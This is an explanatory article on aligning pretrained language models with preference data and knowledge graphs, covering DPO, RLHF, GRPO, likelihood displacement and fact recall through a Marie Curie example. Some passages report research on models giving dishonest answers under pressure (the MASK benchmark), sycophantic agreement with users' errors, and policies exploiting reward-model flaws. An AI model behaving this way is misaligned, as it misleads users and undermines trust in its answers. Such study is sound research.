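# Aligning pretrained language models with preference data and knowledge graphs

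## Pretrained models, preference data and knowledge graphs

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has been trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, but not yet trained on how to behave. Aligning it means making its outputs fit what people want, including that they be true. Developers do this partly with preference data, which record which of two answers someone judged better. They can also use a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, to build training examples, score the model's answers, or supply facts along with a question. The model already holds many facts from pretraining, and further training can change how accurately it reproduces them.

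### Next-token prediction and parametric knowledge

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that really do come next in the training text get higher probabilities. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that pretraining maximises as

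$$\Phi_{LM}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the i-th token of the text $x$, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens. To write an answer, the model draws a token from its distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is therefore a product over the answer's tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

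Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Marie Curie was born in" and, to use invented numbers, splits "Warsaw" into "War", with probability 0.50, and "saw", with probability 0.98 once "War" is in place. The probability of "Warsaw" is then 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49. If "Paris" is a single token with probability 0.30, the model will write "Paris" about three times in ten, even though "Warsaw" is its most likely answer. Each training sentence that puts Curie's birth in Warsaw tends to raise the probability of "Warsaw" slightly, so the model learns the birthplace by predicting sentences, without anyone entering it as a fact. The birthplace is then part of the model's parametric knowledge, which is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone, with no documents or graph supplied.

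This knowledge is broad but uneven. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as stored if a majority of responses on either task were correct. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the source text and two reversed, and required a majority of correct responses on all four. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

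Much of the unevenness corresponds to how often people look up a subject. For Gemini-3-Pro, storage fell only from 99.5% on the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages to 94.5% on the least-visited fifth, but recall of the stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. The order of the question also mattered, as GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. A model may thus correctly give a minor physicist's birthplace but fail to name the physicist when given the birthplace. Small models fail to store many facts in the first place. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. The overall gap between storage and recall is partly due to the definitions, because storage requires at least one success in two tasks, while recall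 requires four out of four. This does not affect the comparison of popular with rare facts, because both are tested the same way.

Pretraining also does not specifically train a model to answer questions. Jiang and colleagues point out that the training text does not necessarily contain guidelines or examples of following a person's intentions, and that some of it is toxic, biased or wrong. A pretrained model given a quiz question may respond with another quiz question, because that is a plausible continuation of a web page. It may also repeat a mistake because it is common in the training text.

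### Example answers and preference pairs

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Each SFT record consists of a prompt and one good answer, so the data contains no examples of answers to avoid. The objective is usually the same sum as in pretraining, but taken only over the answer's tokens, with the prompt as context.

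A preference pair adds that. It holds one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected:

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Of which country is Marie Curie's birthplace the capital? |
| Chosen | Poland. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, which is the capital of Poland. |
| Rejected | France. Marie Curie was born in Paris, the French capital, where she later discovered polonium and radium. |

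The rejected answer is as fluent as the chosen one and slightly more informative. Curie did work in Paris, and the discoveries are real. Only the birthplace is wrong, which makes the country wrong too. Developers can use pairs like this to train a reward model to score answers, or they can train the language model on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).

Jiang and colleagues group the sources of preference labels into people, other models, and simple rules. Human labellers are the most natural source, but they are expensive, they differ from one another, and many are crowd-workers who do not know exactly what the researchers had in mind. A capable language model is cheaper but more prone to hallucination, meaning fluent statements that are false or unsupported. In Constitutional AI, an early example of this approach, a model compared answers for harmlessness by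 following principles written by people. Rules are cheaper still. Developers can label the answer with more upvotes on a question-and-answer site as the better one, or assume that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller model's. These rules are noisy, and developers usually filter the results.

*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, as 170,000 chats between people and an AI assistant, in which the assistant gives two replies and a person marks the better one. SHP, also public, has 385,000 preferences over answers that people wrote, in 18 subject areas. Datasets labelled by models can be larger, such as OpenHermesPreferences, which has about a million preferences.

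None of these procedures guarantees that the chosen answer is true. A labeller who associates Curie with Paris, as many people do, could easily swap the two answers in the table, and the record would still look well formed.

### Triples, paths and hops

A knowledge graph would settle the Curie case. It stores each fact as a triple, written (head, relation, tail), in which the head and the tail are usually entities: people, places, drugs, diseases and so on. Here two triples are enough:

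- (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
- (Warsaw, capital of, Poland)

The tail of the upper triple is the head of the lower one, so they form a path from Marie Curie through Warsaw to Poland. Each triple is one hop, which makes this a two-hop question. It is harder than it looks because it doesn't mention Warsaw, so a model has to supply the city itself and then use it. The wrong answer has the wrong birthplace, but its second step, (Paris, capital of, France), is a correct triple. A checker that tested only whether the capital matched the country would accept this answer.

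Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2012, is the standard general-purpose knowledge graph. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has more than 120 million items and more than 2 billion edits, with people and bots making between 300 and 1,100 edits a minute. Each item has an identifier because names are ambiguous. "Elvis Presley", for example, is the name of both a singer (Q303) and an album (Q610926). Entity linking is the task of matching a name in ordinary text to the right identifier, and a wrong match brings in true facts about the wrong item.

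Besides a triple, a Wikidata statement can have references, which point to a source; a rank, which marks a value as preferred, normal or deprecated; and qualifiers, which add context such as dates. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of the about 1.62 billion statements on 1 January 2025 had qualifiers. Dates matter even in the Curie example. When she was born in 1867, Warsaw was in the Russian Empire and there was no independent Poland. "Poland" is still the right answer because the question is in the present tense, but removing a graph's qualifiers to get clean triples can turn a fact about one period into a claim about all periods.

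Knowledge graphs differ in who maintains them. Cortés and colleagues contrast YAGO, which software builds automatically, with DBpedia, which software builds under community oversight, and Wikidata, which volunteers edit collaboratively. Open editing brings quick corrections but also vandalism and disputes. Wikidata also takes in data from specialised databases and Wikipedia. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) reports misclassified items and over-general class links in some domains of Wikidata, and attributes them partly to its loose editorial policy.

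The US National Library of Medicine produces the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). Its main part, the Metathesaurus, combines existing medical vocabularies. The May 2026 edition has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million distinct names from 195 vocabularies, according to the library's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). New editions come out each May and November, and users need a licence. Relations in UMLS have names such as may_treat, which the library defines as a therapeutic use of an ingredient. A medical triple might therefore read (aspirin, may_treat, headache).

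Most of the work in building UMLS is deciding which names mean the same thing. "Headache", "Cranial Pains" and "Cephalodynia" share one concept identifier, while "nail" has two, one for the body part and one for the surgical device. *Biomedical Vocabulary Alignment at Scale in the UMLS Metathesaurus* (Nguyen, Yip and Bodenreider, 2021) describes how software proposes groups of synonyms, largely from similar spelling, and expert editors make the final decision. It calls the process costly, slow and error-prone. "Alignment" in the title means matching vocabularies, not steering a model. Where two source vocabularies disagree about how concepts relate, the Metathesaurus keeps both versions. The National Library of Medicine's *UMLS® Reference Manual* (2009) states that the result is not "a single consistent view of the world".

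Both graphs record what editors or sources have entered, so an absent triple may only mean that nobody has added it. They are still much easier to check than a neural network. In *Large Knowledge Model*, Chen (2023) describes knowledge graphs as accurate and easy for a person to read and follow, but hard to scale, and language models as covering far more ground but prone to hallucination.

### The central difficulty

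Preference data record what people, or stand-ins for people, like, while a knowledge graph records what somebody has entered as true. The two often agree, but nothing ensures that they do. Training on either one changes the model's weights, and the weights that produce an answer about Marie Curie also help produce answers about other people and cities, and habits such as agreeing with the user. An update that corrects one answer can therefore make others worse. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax when it results from alignment training.

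One experiment gives some evidence of this sharing. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) identified a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a false claim because the user seems to believe it, and removed them from several open models. Sycophancy fell sharply and most other abilities survived, but the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. The experiment deleted weights rather than retraining them, and it concerned how models respond to new information, so it is only indirect evidence about stored facts. It does show that a change aimed at one behaviour can also damage a useful, related one.

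### Lost, unretrieved and unsaid facts

Suppose a model is asked where Marie Curie was born, and it answers "Poland" before a round of training and "France" afterwards. At least three things may have happened. The weights may no longer hold the fact in any usable form. The fact may still be stored, but this question no longer retrieves it, though another wording or a hint would. Or the model may retrieve the fact and not say it, for instance because the user has just insisted that the answer is France. A plain accuracy score counts all three as the same error, but they need different repairs.

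Evidence that models store facts they do not retrieve is fairly strong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collected many candidate answers to each question and measured knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which a scoring method $S$ ranks the correct answer higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

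Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $a$ is a correct answer and $\tilde a$ is an incorrect one. An answer's score can be the probability of generating it or the output of a probe, a small classifier that the researchers train on the model's internal states. Their example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs. Generation probability ordered three of them correctly, a fraction of 0.375, while the probe ordered all eight correctly.

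On about 1,700 questions built from Wikidata triples, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best output-based score across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. A probe shows that information is present in a model's internal states, but not that the model could ever use it.

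Purely behavioural tests support the same conclusion. When Calderon and colleagues let models reason before answering, the models built to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of facts they had not stored. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), the researchers supply only the first token of the right answer and see whether the model completes it, using wrong first tokens of the same type and likelihood as a control. In the Curie case, they would supply the start of "Poland" and, separately, the start of another country's name.

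Detecting knowledge that a model has but doesn't state requires comparing its answers in different settings. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a question under a neutral prompt, checks that the answer is consistent across related questions, and treats it as the model's belief. It then asks the question again under a prompt that gives the model a reason to deceive. If the correct answer is "Poland", a model that says "Poland" in the neutral setting and "France" under pressure has an accurate belief but makes a dishonest statement, while a model that says "France" in both is honest but wrong.

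It is less clear what happens inside a model when it gives in to a mistaken user. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) translated the internal state at each layer into a preference between answers. In two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the difference in this preference between trials where the model resisted the user and trials where it agreed peaked before the final layer and then shrank. The paper interprets this as later layers overriding a right answer. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such peak. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a user's wrong opinion kept the model from ever forming a strong internal preference for the right answer, which looks more like disrupted retrieval than withholding a known answer. The distinction between failing to retrieve an answer and withholding it is probably not sharp in every model.

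Loss is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires showing that no wording, hint, reasoning or probe can recover the fact, and nobody can test them all. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier findings that a fine-tuned model can fail to recall a fact while its internal states still contain information about it. A fall in accuracy after training is therefore good evidence that the model answers worse, but only weak evidence that the training erased anything.

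## How preference data change a model

Developers use preference pairs to change a model's weights in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model favour high-scoring answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Both methods usually follow supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and they share an objective and a formula for how people choose between answers.

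### From comparisons to a reward

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

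The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the Curie answer that names Poland has a score of 2.0 and the one that names France has 0.5, the predicted probability that a labeller chooses Poland is $\sigma(2.0 - 0.5) = 0.82$. Adding ten to both scores would not change this probability.

To build a reward model, developers typically take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise

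$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. The scores above give a loss of 0.20. If the reward model had them the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.70.

The scores that minimise this loss reproduce the labellers' choices, including their mistakes. If 60% of labellers picked the answer with Paris in it, that answer's best-fitting score would be $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the other answer's.

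### Reward minus drift

In the next stage, developers call the model they are training the policy, $\pi_\theta$, and keep a frozen copy of the starting point as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the log of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized.

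The invented model of the previous section completed "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw" at probability 0.49, "Paris" at 0.30 and other continuations at 0.21. Suppose "Warsaw" receives a reward of 1 and everything else 0, with $\beta = 1$. An unchanged policy has an expected reward of 0.49 and no penalty for drifting from the original model. A policy that always writes "Warsaw" has a reward of 1 but a penalty of $\log(1/0.49) = 0.71$, which leaves 0.29. The best policy writes "Warsaw" with probability 0.72, and its penalty of 0.11 leaves 0.61. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for drift is so light that the best policy writes "Warsaw" more than 99.99% of the time.

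*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives the usual reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and a policy that moves too far from them can find poor answers that score highly. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy may end up giving only a single high-scoring answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) adds that the penalty keeps the policy from drifting into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward.

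### PPO and GRPO

An answer is a string of separate tokens, so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly and use reinforcement learning instead. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of answers that scored higher than expected.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm, subtracts the drift penalty $\beta(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each answer's score. Another model, the critic, predicts the reward, and the answer's advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted one. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set percentage, say 20%, from its old value in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

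Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the critic. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group itself supplies the expected reward:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers the question about the country of Curie's birthplace four times, and a checker gives 1 for "Poland" and 0 for anything else. If only one answer is "Poland", the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

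| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 | +1.73 |
| France | 0 | −0.58 |
| France | 0 | −0.58 |
| Russia | 0 | −0.58 |

Each token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and training maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}[\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}$$

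where $o_i$ is the i-th answer, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on each update. The KL penalty sits in the objective itself here, whereas PPO folds it into the reward.

If all four answers were wrong, their rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing about the fact from them. GRPO therefore could not reinforce facts that a model stores but never produces, like those Gekhman and colleagues found with their probe. But a rare right answer counts heavily. One right answer among 64 has an advantage of 7.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

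*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each and a KL coefficient of 0.04. The trained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. If the same holds for facts, GRPO should help a model recall stored facts more than it teaches new ones, although this experiment tested only mathematics.

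### The DPO shortcut

DPO starts from the observation that the objective above has an exact solution. For one prompt, and with the KL term written out, the task is to maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers from $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

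Now define a new distribution, with a constant $Z(x)$ that makes its probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. In the Warsaw example with $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies 0.49 by $e$ to get 1.33 and leaves the remaining 0.51 unchanged. Dividing 1.33 by the total, 1.84, gives the 0.72 quoted earlier.

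For a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the policy for $\pi^*$ and putting the result into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

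$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began.

Training now needs only the preference pairs, the policy and the reference model. It doesn't need a reward model, a critic or newly generated answers.

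Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film-review sentiment, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. None of the three tasks measured factual accuracy, so the results support DPO as a way to fit preferences but don't show how it affects accuracy.

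### A pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen Curie answer (Poland) a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one (France) −22. These are invented but ordinary values for answers of about twenty tokens. The DPO loss depends on the margin, $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, which is the chosen answer's change minus the rejected answer's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper:

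| State of training | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen gains 1, rejected loses 1 | −19 | −23 | 2 | 0.598 |
| Chosen loses 1, rejected loses 5 | −21 | −27 | 4 | 0.513 |

The loss is lowest in the case where the right answer has become less likely. Its log-probability has dropped by 1, so the model is only 37% as likely to write it as before. The loss still improves because the wrong answer's log-probability has dropped by more.

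This may not matter for style, because many wordings are equally polite, but a factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If the same changes happened to the one-word completions, "Warsaw" would fall from 0.49 to 0.18 and "Paris" from 0.30 to 0.002. The total for all other completions would rise from 0.21 to 0.82, so the model would mostly name other cities or avoid the question. A test that checked only whether the model ranks Warsaw above Paris would still show a clear improvement.

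### Falling probability of the chosen answer

In practice, preference training often lowers the probability of the preferred answer, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. To study it in the simplest setting they could construct, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, and one pair of one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Most of the lost probability went harmlessly to variants such as lowercase "yes". But when OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

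In their explanation, a model sets each token's probability by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for that token, and a closer match means a higher probability. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the pair is "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes what they share, including the negative meaning, and the remaining direction can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

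For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal states. The score is $\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$, where $H^+$ is the sum of those states over the chosen answer and $H^-$ is the sum over the rejected one. A high score predicts that training will lower the probability of the chosen answer. They ranked the pairs in a public dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest scores.

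Preference training can substantially weaken the behavior it is meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, with one marked as better. The training cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Factual pairs may run the same risk, since the chosen and rejected answers can differ in a single name, but the evidence is inconclusive. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall, so answers with similar wording may still differ inside the model. Some methods for pairs built from a knowledge graph apply the preference loss only to the words that state the fact.

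*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of chosen answers also fell on data the model had not trained on. Once a chosen answer's probability starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% under a modified loss that pulls harder towards the reference model as a chosen answer's probability falls. Developers who track these probabilities during the first pass could therefore detect most of the declines early.

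Noisy labels can also lower the probability of the preferred answer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance the model currently implies, and lowers it when the true chance is lower. If labellers choose Warsaw only 60% of the time and the model already implies an 80% chance, further training lowers Warsaw's probability.

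### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, so that its own probability counts as well as the gap. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{DPO} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the chosen answer's length in tokens. Take the chosen Curie answer as 20 tokens long and set $\alpha = 1$. The added term is then 1.00 at the start, 0.95 if the answer gains 1 in log-probability, and 1.05 if it loses 1. The total loss is 1.548 when the right answer becomes more likely and 1.563 when both answers fall, so the better outcome now has the lower loss. The difference is small, and because the term is divided by length, it disappears for answers of 24 tokens or more. The term weakens the incentive to let the right answer fall without always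 removing it.

Pang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Llama-2-70B-Chat. They had the model write 30 solutions to each problem and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. The model scored 55.6% before this training. SFT on the chosen solutions raised the score to 65.2%, plain DPO on the pairs to 61.8%, and DPO with the added term to 73.1%. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training with plain DPO but rose with the added term. SFT alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions along with the chosen ones, which may be why it did worse than DPO with the added term.

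The term is now easy to use because TRL, an open-source training library, offers it as a setting (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). But it isn't always the best fix. In the refusal experiment, it stopped the collapse, whereas keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate further. The term also trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, which makes the model more likely to repeat any false statement in that answer.

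### What the KL term protects

The KL penalty limits how far a model drifts from an earlier version of itself, on average, over the training prompts. This helps keep its text fluent and varied, but only weakly protects any particular fact the model has learned.

Suppose the reference model gives "Paris" as Curie's birthplace with probability 0.30, and the trained policy always does. The KL divergence on that prompt is $\log(1/0.30) = 1.20$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.12 points of reward. If the reward model scores "Paris" half a point higher than other answers, perhaps because labellers liked the anecdote that came with it, the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. Averaged over 1,000 training prompts, the divergence would rise by about 0.001, too little to notice in the training curves. If the training data contain no question about Curie, nothing penalizes this change, even though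 updates for other prompts alter the same weights.

The KL penalty also does not depend on whether an answer is true, so it resists correcting a mistake in the reference model as strongly as it resists losing an equally probable fact. DPO gives an even looser guarantee. Although it is derived from the KL objective, its loss uses only the two answers in each pair, so training does not measure how far the policy has moved on any other answer.

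Many recipes weaken the protection further. Pang and colleagues train in rounds and use the previous round's model as the new reference, as does the multi-round version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. Each round limits drift only from the previous model, so the distance from the original can keep growing. Other recipes omit the penalty for drifting from the reference, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics and scores answers with a rule-based checker. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which trains research agents, keeps the penalty and uses two language models as judges.

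### Which pairs help most

Recent studies appear to disagree about what makes a good preference pair. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) find in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. Performance rose consistently when they improved the chosen answers and held the rejected ones fixed, but changed little when they varied the rejected answers instead.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, find that the difference in quality between two answers can be enough to improve a model, even if both answers are poor. They took a public preference dataset and removed every answer from models about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with the worse rejected ones, raised it from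 63.9 to 64.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the score went from 71.8 to 65.7 with SFT and to 72.0 with DPO. In a larger test, they paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model whose makers had used much stronger models to write and judge the data.

A result from Pan and colleagues helps to reconcile the two. If chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

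$$\pi_{DPO}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. The reference model is right 70% of the time, the chosen answers 60%, and the rejected answers 40%. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a model that is right 84% of the time, better than any of the three. If the rejected answers come from the reference model itself, the formula reduces to the distribution of chosen answers, so the model is right 60% of the time. Good chosen answers are essential in that case but matter much less when the rejected answers are clearly worse. Geng and colleagues also find that the chosen answers should not be much weaker than the model being trained.

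Training on the difference between preferred and rejected answers can push a model too far, because the difference gives a direction but no stopping point. Geng and colleagues took a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, after which it wrote 81. If the better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, more confident or more agreeable, the model may exaggerate those traits in the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports such a case in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose rate of agreement with users' mistakes more than doubled after its DPO stage and stayed high through later reinforcement learning. Pairs built from a stronger and a weaker model raised this rate more than pairs that GPT-4.1 had helped to select.

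Which answers the data cover also matters, because DPO has no direct means of promoting a right answer that appears in no pair. Pan and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, a DPO step leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the answer cannot appear in the data. In real networks the probabilities of such answers do change, as that of "Yes" did when the training pair contained only "No" and "Never".

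The value of a pair also depends on the model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence by comparing the weight change it causes with the change that would improve results on held-out pairs. They did this for 5,000 pairs and two small models, then split the pairs into three equal groups by influence. Pairs with low influence made held-out results worse. Those with high influence helped briefly and then led to overfitting, while the middle group gave steady gains. Some pairs helped one model and harmed the other. Exact influence took about ten hours to compute for a 1-billion-parameter model, so they devised an approximation that takes five minutes. Training on the 50–64% of pairs it selected raised win rates by 13.58% on average compared with training on all pairs. Win rates measure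 what a judge prefers, not whether the model retains facts, so choosing data to limit the alignment tax requires a separate measure of knowledge.

### Methods in use in 2026

Most published recipes now combine these methods. *WildTrace* (October 2026) reports that training after pretraining typically uses SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and that GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both openly documented, use the three methods in that order, with reinforcement learning based on rewards that a program can check. Srivastava and Aggarwal judge that RLHF remains dominant for alignment, while checkable rewards have brought large gains in step-by-step reasoning.

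DPO is now also used to add reasoning ability after imitation stops helping. *Olmo 3* (2025) does this by pairing answers that no longer improve the model under SFT with even worse ones. DPO also does not require a fixed dataset. Gao and colleagues point out that developers can run it on pairs the current policy has just written, as long as something can judge them.

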